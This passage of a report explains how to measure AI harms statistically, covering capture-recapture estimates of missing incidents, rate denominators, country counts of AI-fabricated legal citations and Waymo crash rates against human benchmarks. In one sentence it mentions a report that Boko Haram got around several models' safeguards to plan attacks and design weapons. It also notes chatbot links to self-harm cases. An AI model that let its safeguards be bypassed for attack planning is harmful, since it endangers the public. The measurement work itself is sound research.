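*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the comparison to 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. "Societal risks", which include lost jobs, election interference and deception, appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43.0% of Middle Eastern ones, against 50.6% worldwide. Content safety, which covers child abuse material, sexual deepfakes and violent content, appeared in 15.6% of Middle Eastern articles, 11.5% of European ones and 7.6% of African ones. These figures are less reliable than those for the six countries, because GPT-4o's F1 score on the new set of categories was only 0.60. The researchers kept the six categories in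 which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the true examples, but it also put many incorrect examples in those categories.

The two studies used the same news index over the same period, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both measure how a country's coverage divides among topics, so neither shows whether Canada has more recorded incidents per person than India because it has more reporters on the subject. Testing that would require counting reporters or articles per person and comparing those counts with the incident records.

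### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Researchers can sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete lists. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist can catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases their records miss. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites applications to cancer registries, tuberculosis in Portugal and HIV.

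For incidents, let n1 be the number in the first database, n2 the number in the second and m the number in both. The share of the second database's incidents that also appear in the first, m ÷ n2, estimates the share of all incidents that the first one caught. Dividing n1 by that share gives:

**estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m**

Here is how it might work for two countries, with invented numbers.

| | Country A | Country B |
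|---|---|---|
| In the first database (n1) | 200 | 20 |
| In the second database (n2) | 300 | 30 |
| In both (m) | 100 | 2 |
| Different incidents on record | 400 | 48 |
| Estimated total | 600 | 300 |
| Estimated share on record | 67% | 16% |

Country A has more than eight times as many recorded incidents as Country B, but the estimates suggest that it actually had only twice as many. The databases overlap much less in Country B, which suggests that both miss most of the incidents there. The estimate for Country B is very sensitive to this overlap, which consists of only two incidents. With three shared incidents, the estimated total would be 200, and with one it would be 600.

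*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applies a correction of this kind to rates of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. One of the source lists held 62% of the known cases among personnel who were not deployed to the Gulf, but only 34% of those among personnel who were. The known cases gave annual rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for the deployed and 0.38 for the others. Correction raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7. The results also depended on the choice of statistical model, with six models giving estimates of 40 to 53 cases among the deployed.

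*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of fatal incidents and deaths for each period or region. A similar method could estimate the number of AI incidents and people harmed in each country.

The simple formula assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other, which is untrue of the AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM draw on largely the same sources, and by May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in AIID. Events covered by a famous newspaper also tend to enter both databases, while obscure ones tend to enter neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

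Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur and 100 of them make the national news. Each database independently records 60% of those 100 and none of the other 900. Each has 60 entries, with 36 in common, so the formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100. This is the correct number of events that made the news, but it leaves out the other 900. Even if each database also recorded 2% of those 900, the estimate would rise only to about 167.

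Missed matches between databases push the estimate the other way, making it too high, because they make the overlap look too small. To merge the three databases, *Whose Risks Count?* first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or an article's web address, then used a language model to judge whether similar records dated within 45 days of each other described the same incident. When unsure, the model had to keep the records separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for building a list, but it can inflate a capture-recapture estimate. In Country B above, missing one of the two shared incidents would double the estimate. Differences in scope have a similar effect, since an event that only one database accepts can never appear in both. An analyst should therefore compare only events that meet both databases' definitions.

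Adding a third database can help when databases share sources, because a statistical model can then account for the tendency of two of them to list the same events. But no number of news-based databases can reveal a harm that could not have entered any of them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. To find this harm, someone would have to test the model or examine the lender's decisions.

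The American self-harm cases show how large the unrecorded part can be. For 2024 and 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found eight records about individuals in AIID and four individual cases in AIM. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of eight if all four AIM cases are also in AIID, and 32 if only one is. But Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of harmful conversations for those two years add up to about 6.4 million. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury or death, and no reporter saw them. At best, capture-recapture estimates the number of cases of the kind that reach the news.

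### What a skewed record is still good for

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a harm can happen. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* attributes the severity to the procedure around the detector, which did not require anyone to confirm the alert before police responded. A school in Madrid or Nairobi could require that confirmation without knowing whether such errors are more common in Maryland.

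Mengesha and colleagues treat incident counts as a lower bound on harm. They argue that this is reasonable for most kinds of harm, even if a database counts some events more than once, because under-reporting is so widespread. For a single country and a narrow kind of harm, removing duplicates first would be safer, since 85 records in AIM contained only four cases.

An incident in one country can be a warning to others, because companies sell the same models around the world. Iradukunda makes this argument for investing in African monitoring. Her main example is a July 2026 report on misuse, which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had got around the safeguards of several widely available models to plan attacks and design weapons. Groups elsewhere could exploit the same weaknesses. The argument also applies to side effects, since a medical chatbot that misreads a drug name in Lagos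 may misread it in London.

Researchers can also compare incidents within a database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts that sampling bias heavily affects AIID's statistics, and uses the news reports to study how people responded to harms. Of 962 incidents, only 48 had a report that AIID's editors had tagged as a response, such as a public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. The paper found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI received more substantial responses than individual users, for instance a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demand for new laws. These comparisons don't require a complete list of incidents, but they can still mislead if the press is more likely to report a response when the victim is a large organisation.

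## What should incident counts be divided by?

To compare harm in two places, we need to know how much people use AI in each. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, cited a count of 239 cases in which American lawyers had given courts material that AI had made up. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) checked the number against the underlying spreadsheet and found it credible. Whether 239 is a lot depends on how many lawyers were using AI, and for how many filings.

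### Rates, ratios and chance

Dividing one harm rate by another gives a rate ratio. In this invented example, clinics in two regions use the same AI tool to write up patients' notes.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 5 million | 1 million |
| Harmful errors | 10 | 4 |
| Errors per million notes | 2 | 4 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 1.0 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 10.2 |

Region A has more errors, but Region B has twice the rate, so the rate ratio is 2.

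Region B had only four errors, though, and could easily have had two or seven with the same underlying risk. If errors happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Analysts use it to calculate the 95% intervals in the last row. The method produces a range that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

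For a rate ratio based on counts *a* and *b*, a common approximation divides and multiplies the ratio by the same factor:

**factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))**

With 10 and 4 errors, the factor is about 3.2, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 6.4. Region B could be safer than Region A or up to about six times as dangerous. With ten times as many notes and errors in both regions, the ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from 1.4 to 2.9.

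These intervals allow only for chance. If clinics in Region B report twice as large a share of their errors, the interval will be centred on the wrong number, and more data will narrow it without correcting that. The interval will also be too narrow if errors come in batches, as when a lawyer pastes one made-up case into six briefs.

### Choosing a denominator

| Denominator | Where it is useful | Main weakness |
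|---|---|---|
| Population | Comparing the burden of harm on whole countries | Includes people who never encounter the system |
| Users | Harms that build up in a person, such as emotional dependence | Treats someone who uses a chatbot hourly like someone who tries it once |
| Conversations | Wrong or dangerous answers from a chatbot | Most conversations carry no risk of the harm in question |
| Decisions | Hiring, lending and benefits | Organisations seldom publish the number |
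| Miles | Driving systems | Some miles are much harder to drive than others |

The number of organisations that own a system is a poor substitute for any of these. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose when AI helps to screen candidates, and vendors don't report how many decisions it influences. One company could use the same software to reject a thousand times as many people as another.

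Medicine has better records, but the right denominator isn't obvious there either. Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, describes three options. The first is to count every output of the model, whether or not a clinician sees it. But a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current hospital systems can't trace which one contributed to an injury. The second is to count AI-assisted decisions, in which the model makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could log these, but most don't. The third is to count patient encounters in which any AI system was active. This is the easiest number to estimate, but it gives a trivial background alert the same weight as a diagnosis.

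The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for these two invented hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 20 | 10 | A |
| Per million model outputs | 20 (1,000,000 outputs) | 40 (250,000 outputs) | B |
| Per 1,000 AI-assisted decisions | 1 (20,000 decisions) | 1 (10,000 decisions) | Neither |
| Per 1,000 patient encounters | 4 (5,000 encounters) | 2 (5,000 encounters) | A |

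Hospital A's model produces four times as many outputs per patient, which makes each output look safer. A patient choosing between the hospitals would care most about the rate per encounter. The developer might care more about the rate per output, and a manager who wants to know how well clinicians handle the model's advice would look at the rate per decision.

None of these rates can establish that the AI caused the harm. Santoro points out that establishing causation requires a comparison with unassisted care. If doctors use the model mainly for their sickest patients, for example, AI-assisted decisions will have worse outcomes even if the advice is good. Santoro also wants denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since the rate can be low for a whole hospital but high for a small group of its patients.

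### How much AI does each country use?

Nobody publishes a count of AI uses for every country. The closest substitutes are estimates from AI companies, each of which has data on only part of the market.

Anthropic's Economic Index compares each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, with that country's share of the working-age population. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT or a local model will therefore look like a light user of AI. The index also misses places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China.

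Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. Microsoft starts with data from its own products, then adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The estimates depend most on this adjustment in countries where people go online mainly by phone. They cover only how many people use AI, so they can't distinguish a country of heavy users from one of occasional users. National surveys can ask people how often they use AI and what for, but one survey may ask about the past week and another about the past three months.

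All these sources mainly measure tools that people choose to use. They are little help with a face-recognition gate or an algorithm that flags benefit claims, because the people it harms may not know it exists.

Even the figures for the United States are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, assumed that about 18% were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The second figure is about 70% of the US population, including children. It probably overstates the number of people, because someone who uses two chatbots can be counted twice. In a survey they cite, 72% of the US adults who had used chatbots for health information had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at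 least 19% had used both.

### A worked example: made-up citations in court

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised there was little data on their hallucinations. The database he started as a result had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The latest breakdown by country is from 12 October, when Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

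Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists documents in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing, and finds or implies that a party relied on made-up material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it doesn't try to cover every fake citation. If a judge misses a fake citation, or the other side spots it and the parties settle, there is usually nothing to list.

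The United States has 68% of these cases and about 4% of the world's people, so it has about 50 times as many cases per person as the rest of the world. Per ChatGPT user, it has only about ten times as many, though we don't know how many of those users were preparing court documents.

Comparisons between individual countries need counts from about the same date. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June. A few days earlier, Mach's *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (2026) reported at least 150 Canadian decisions after the country's first, so at least 151 in all. For the United Kingdom, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that his separate list reached 100 entries in October.

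| | Canada, late May | US, early June | UK, late October | US, mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases recorded | 151 | 1,058 | 100 | 1,492 |
| Per million people | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Per 10,000 lawyers | 11.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 11.5 |

The last row assumes, in round numbers, 1.3 million lawyers in the United States, 200,000 in the United Kingdom and 130,000 in Canada.

The United States had seven times as many cases as Canada, but Canada had about 1.2 times as many per person and 1.4 times as many per lawyer. The 95% interval for the ratio per person runs from 1.0 to 1.4, so chance could account for most of that lead. The lead per lawyer doesn't depend on an exact number of lawyers, since Canada would need more than about 185,000 of them for its rate to fall below the American one. The dates of the counts matter more. Comparing Canada's count from May with the American count from October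 would put the United States ahead per person, but only because the American count covers four more months.

Canada's position also depends on how a case is defined. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counted 138 Canadian decisions about fictitious citations between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. The court found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 102 of them. If a similar share of Charlotin's Canadian cases lacked such a finding or presumption, and all the American cases had one, Canada's rate would drop to about 2.7 cases per million people, below that of the United States.

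Fake citations may also be easier to catch in Canada. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that Canadian legal information centres on one free public database, CanLII, and quotes a court's remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is this easy. A free database should raise the share of fakes that courts detect, but it should also help careful people remove them before filing, so it could raise or lower the overall count.

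The British figures are low by either measure, even though Lee's definition is broader than Charlotin's and includes suspected and disputed uses of AI, as well as related false citations. Israel, by contrast, had four times as many decisions per person as the United States for 15–31 May 2025 and 10–23 January 2026 combined. Copies of the database show seven Israeli decisions and 60 American ones for those dates, and Israel has about 10 million people. With so few cases, the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 8.7. Israel also has roughly twice as many lawyers per person as the United States, so dividing by lawyers instead would roughly halve that ratio.

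### Who is looking for the cases?

Charlotin told Robert that he covers American cases especially well because it is easier to get information about court proceedings there. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin names some of the people who refer cases to him. In a January 2026 copy of his database, which then held 912 cases, 44 of the newest 50 entries were from the United States. Ten of those 44 credited a named contributor, nine of them Jesse Schaefer and one Robert Freund. None of the six foreign entries did, but with numbers this small that would happen by chance about one time in four. Elsewhere in the database, Charlotin also credits a Canadian case, an Ontario landlord-and-tenant dispute, to a source called Courtready.

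Charlotin might have found the ten American cases anyway. If he would otherwise have missed 23% of all American entries, including these ten, the June rate would have been 2.4 cases per million people instead of 3.1. The geographic pattern of recorded made-up citations therefore partly reflects where a few people look for them.

The two main American legal research services now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. These warnings can be used to check how much incident counts depend on who does the searching. UNC Law Library compared the number of warnings with Charlotin's count in early June.

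| Source | Federal cases | State cases (Lexis and Westlaw include territories) |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

Charlotin's list had only 12% more federal cases than Westlaw, but more than twice as many state cases. Some of the difference may come from definitions, which vary among the three sources. Still, federal cases outnumber state cases four to one in Westlaw and only two to one in Charlotin's list. A comparison between American states would therefore be less reliable than one between federal districts.

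### Lawyers and people without one

Dividing all cases by the number of lawyers is flawed because most of the cases don't involve a lawyer's mistake. In October, according to Vaquill AI, 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 fell into neither group, and one fell into both. A rate of mistakes by lawyers should count only the 587, which gives about 4.5 per 10,000 lawyers.

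Applying the same restriction to Britain widens the gap. Lee provisionally classifies 18% of his entries as involving lawyers and law firms, 64% as involving people without a lawyer, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Eighteen entries among 200,000 lawyers is 0.9 per 10,000, a fifth of the American rate. If all the mixed or unclear entries involved lawyers, the American rate would still be 2.5 times as high. Different definitions would not easily explain a gap that large, but it could still reflect how many judges write about the problem and who reads their decisions.

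The American record has about 1.5 times as many cases from people without lawyers as from lawyers, but Lee rightly warns that such figures don't establish comparative rates. The rates depend on how many AI-assisted documents each group files. If people without lawyers file more than about 60% of these documents, they make these mistakes less often per document than lawyers do. If they file a quarter, a figure invented for illustration, their rate is about 4.5 times the lawyers' rate. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes people without lawyers as the group most likely to rely on language models for drafting and least likely to have access to commercial legal databases, which gives some reason to expect a higher rate.

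Dividing incidents by a court's caseload instead of the number of lawyers gives only a rough rate. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025. Charlotin's 720 federal decisions would amount to about 1.1 per 1,000 pending cases, but they span several years and include criminal cases, and one lawsuit can produce dozens of filings. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that 719 recorded cases were a tiny fraction of American litigation, but acknowledges that courts may miss others.

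Charlotin has also concluded that there aren't many cases "all things considered". That may be true of litigation as a whole, but it doesn't show how often an AI-assisted filing contains a fake. If only one lawsuit in 50 involved AI drafting, 1.1 cases per 1,000 lawsuits would mean 55 per 1,000 AI-assisted lawsuits.

### When to give up on a rate

The SORT template from Mengesha and colleagues can expose a mismatch between numerator and denominator before anyone starts counting. Its subject and opportunity define the denominator, its risk event defines the numerator, and its timeframe must apply to both. For example, dividing the database's total by the number of lawyers doesn't show how often lawyers make mistakes, or how often people without lawyers do. Answering the first question requires a count of the filings that lawyers prepared with a text generator, and answering the second requires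 a separate count of such filings by people without lawyers.

Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for harm and exposure into four tiers. The right-hand column shows the tiers applied to the number of AI-assisted court filings.

| Tier | Method | What it could mean for court filings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source | Courts require a declaration of AI use and publish the totals |
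| 2 | Combining partial sources | An analyst multiplies total filings by the share that a survey suggests are AI-assisted |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | Court clerks and lawyers estimate the share |
| 4 | Abstention | The analyst publishes no rate |

Surveys of lawyers would be a natural source for the second tier, but they often measure any use of AI at work rather than its use in drafting briefs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. An associate who only asks a chatbot to summarise emails counts as a user but adds nothing to the number of AI-drafted briefs.

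Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining if the experts can't agree, or if the top of their plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. They treat abstention as a finding because it identifies data that someone needs to collect. Confidence in a rate can be no higher than confidence in its numerator or denominator, whichever is weaker, so a perfect count of court decisions doesn't make a rate reliable if the number of filings is a guess.

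They also express uncertainty as a factor. If an estimate is 10,000 and its factor is 3, the 95% interval runs from about 3,300 to 30,000. Suppose an analyst estimated AI-assisted filings in Canada and the United States, each with a factor of 3, and found that Canada had 1.2 times as many recorded cases per filing. If the two errors are independent, the factor for the ratio is about 4.7, and its interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 5.7. Either country could therefore have a rate several times higher than the other's, even before allowing for differences in detection.

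The method was designed to compare two periods. Biases are less likely to cancel when it is used to compare countries, because Canadian and American courts and collectors differ even in the same year. An analyst who compares places will therefore probably abstain more often than one who follows a single country over time.

### Comparing shares instead of rates

Drug-safety monitors receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but they often have no denominator because they don't know how many people took the drug. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of reports about one drug that involve, say, liver damage with the same share for all other drugs.

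The same calculation works with countries in place of drugs. Here are some invented incident records.

| | Discrimination | Other harms | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30 (a) | 70 (b) | 100 |
| Other countries | 100 (c) | 900 (d) | 1,000 |

**PRR = (a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d))**

Discrimination makes up 30% of the records from Country A and 10% of the others, so the ratio is 3. A widely used screening rule in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. Country A would easily meet all three criteria, and an investigator would then read the 30 records.

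The PRR is useful because some biases cancel out. If journalists in Country A had covered only half as many incidents of every kind, there would be 15 records of discrimination out of 50, and the ratio would still be 3. It would change if they had neglected discrimination more than other harms. But the PRR also hides differences in the overall rate of harm. If every kind of AI harm were five times as common in one country as elsewhere, each kind's share of incidents would be the same as elsewhere, and every ratio would be 1.

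A surplus of one kind of report can also hide another. Suppose a collector in Country A adds 200 records of made-up court citations. Discrimination now accounts for 30 of 300 records, or 10%, and the ratio, which was 3, falls to 1, although the number of discrimination records hasn't changed. Drug-safety specialists call this masking. It is likely in the African incident records, which include many deepfakes, scams and frauds. Someone looking for side effects could remove such misuse from all countries' records and then recalculate the ratio.

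The comparison group can also cause masking. Suppose the other countries have 1,000 records, 100 of them about discrimination, and the United States supplied 500 of the total and 80 of the discrimination records. The remaining countries would have 20 discrimination records out of 500, or 4%, and Country A's ratio against them would be 7.5 instead of 3. Because one country supplies nearly half of some databases, an analyst should calculate the ratio both with and without it.

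## Do driverless cars crash more in some cities than in others?

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems for which outsiders can calculate a harm rate in each city. US rules require companies to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes how many miles its robotaxis drive in each city without a human driver. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes this mileage.

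Other drivers caused many of the reported crashes, so those crashes are not AI side effects. The reports can still show whether driverless cars crash more often in some places than in others.

### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first, companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its undercarriage as it turned into a parking lot.

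The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a driverless-car crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

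Companies therefore no longer have to report a light bump from behind, and such bumps used to be common. In 429 of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, the automated vehicle was standing still. A monthly chart of all reports could show a drop in June 2025 even if the cars drove as before. NHTSA keeps the data from before and after the change in separate files. The change also affects comparisons between cities. By June 2026, about 31% of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix were from before 2025, compared with 3% in Austin, so Phoenix's total includes more crashes from the years when companies had to report scratches.

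Injury counts may have changed slightly too. Read literally, the order no longer covers a light rear-end crash after which a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. But Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury.

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency describes the order as an early-warning system for defects that wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and declines to add mileage because of the extra burden on companies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give researchers another chance to ask for mileage. For now, they depend on what Waymo chooses to publish. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had dozens of crashes in the federal data, but researchers lack the mileage to calculate a comparable rate.

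### The insurance institute's study

Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, but robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this mismatch by reading the reports one by one. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund.

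The researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They dropped events that weren't really crashes, took place off public roads or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes if an airbag had inflated, and probably no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total.

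Before this sorting, San Francisco had 442 of the 736 crashes and Phoenix had 136, but those totals included several companies, supervised test drives and many trivial bumps. The sorted data show 25 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco and 31 in Phoenix.

For the human comparison, Teoh and colleagues used police crash records and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. The rates below are crashes per million miles, with a 95% Poisson interval for Waymo's rate.

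| City | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Interval | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 0.4 to 13.0 | 3.48 | +4% |

Across the four cities, Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers included every uncertain case in that total. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the rate would have been 88% below that of human drivers.

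Austin's result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 4% above it. Even the gap between San Francisco and Phoenix is uncertain. San Francisco's rate was 1.4 times Phoenix's, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, inside or outside its car. The latest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271 million miles. The crash counts below are calculated from the published miles and rates.

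| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Austin now has the lowest rate of the five. Three months earlier, in Waymo's figures through March, its rate was 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, the same as San Francisco's. The published rates imply 11 crashes at both dates, so Austin's rate fell because the cars drove another 5.3 million miles without another injury crash. A ranking that can change this much in three months is weak evidence about a city's roads.

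### Why San Francisco looks weak in one study and strong in the other

In San Francisco, driverless cars have a modest advantage over human drivers in the IIHS study but their largest advantage of any city in Waymo's figures. The table shows the steps from the first result to the second. The third row applies Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes to the IIHS figures.

| What the comparison counts | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
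|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| IIHS: crashes with an injury or death | 0.31 | 1.28 | −76% |
| The same, assuming police miss 32% of human injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.88 | −83% |
| Waymo: any reported injury, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

How far Waymo's crash rate is below the human rate depends most on the type of crash counted. When Teoh and colleagues count only crashes with an injury or death, the results are similar in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, with Waymo's rate 76% to 82% below the human rate.

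Police records may explain why minor crashes change the result so much in San Francisco. In the records for its urban area, 53% of human drivers' crashes involved an injury or death, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 instead of $1,000, might account for some of Phoenix's extra minor crashes. But Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco, and its drivers had twice as many recorded non-injury crashes per mile. Perhaps police around San Francisco record fewer non-injury crashes. The researchers applied the same standard to Waymo's crashes everywhere, so gaps in the local police records would make Waymo look worse. If the San Francisco area had recorded non-injury crashes at the Los Angeles rate, the human rate would have been about 3.5, and Waymo's would have been 56% lower than the human rate instead of 35%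 lower.

The comparison also depends on the year. According to the federal estimates, human driving in the San Francisco area rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, which lowered the human crash rate by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. But holding the 2024 mileage at its 2023 level would widen Waymo's overall advantage in San Francisco only from 35% to 41%.

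Waymo's rate is also twice as high in the last row as in the one above it. The later figures include another year and a half of driving, and Waymo counts any alleged injury. The IIHS researchers excluded 31 of the 56 crashes with minor injuries in their full sample because they thought a reasonable person wouldn't have called the police. Waymo's advantage still grows, because the human benchmark rises even more, from 1.88 to 6.71. Most of that rise probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark covers an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's service in those years was roughly limited to San Francisco.

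### Matching the benchmark to the streets

A fair benchmark would show how often people crash on the streets where Waymo drives. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, matched human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's figures also use a method that Chen and colleagues described in 2024 in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. It works in four steps:

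1. Divide the area into small map cells.
2. In each cell, divide human crashes by human miles to get a crash rate.
3. Work out what share of Waymo's miles falls in each cell.
4. Multiply each cell's human rate by Waymo's share of miles there, and add up the results.

**benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)**

Epidemiologists call this kind of reweighting standardisation and use it, for example, to compare death rates in a town full of pensioners and a town full of students. Here is an invented city with two cells.

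| | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 8 | 10% | 70% |
| Suburbs | 2 | 90% | 30% |

People in this city have 2.6 crashes per million miles (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2). If they divided their driving between downtown and the suburbs as the robotaxis do, they would have 6.2 (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2). A robotaxi fleet with 1.5 crashes per million miles has a rate 42% below the first figure and 76% below the second.

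The benchmark changes as the service expands. For San Francisco it was 7.47 in the figures Waymo published through December 2025, then 7.25 in March and 6.71 in June. The most likely reason is that a growing share of Waymo's miles there came from places where people crash less often.

The method doesn't correct for some differences. The human mileage data are annual averages, so they can't separate day from night. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported in every city, based on a national estimate, though it cites evidence that the share varies by place. None of its current cities gets much snow, so the data can't show whether a driverless car would do worse in a snowy city.

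### Borrowing from other cities

An insurer covering robotaxis in a new city needs to estimate crash risk before any crashes have happened there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a way to do this using data from cities where Waymo already operates. The paper uses 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, all reported under the new rule, and an estimated 116 million miles of driving. Most of these crashes are minor, so the rates are much higher than those for crashes with injuries.

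The simplest version is a standard actuarial formula that blends each city's own crash rate with the overall rate:

**city estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate**

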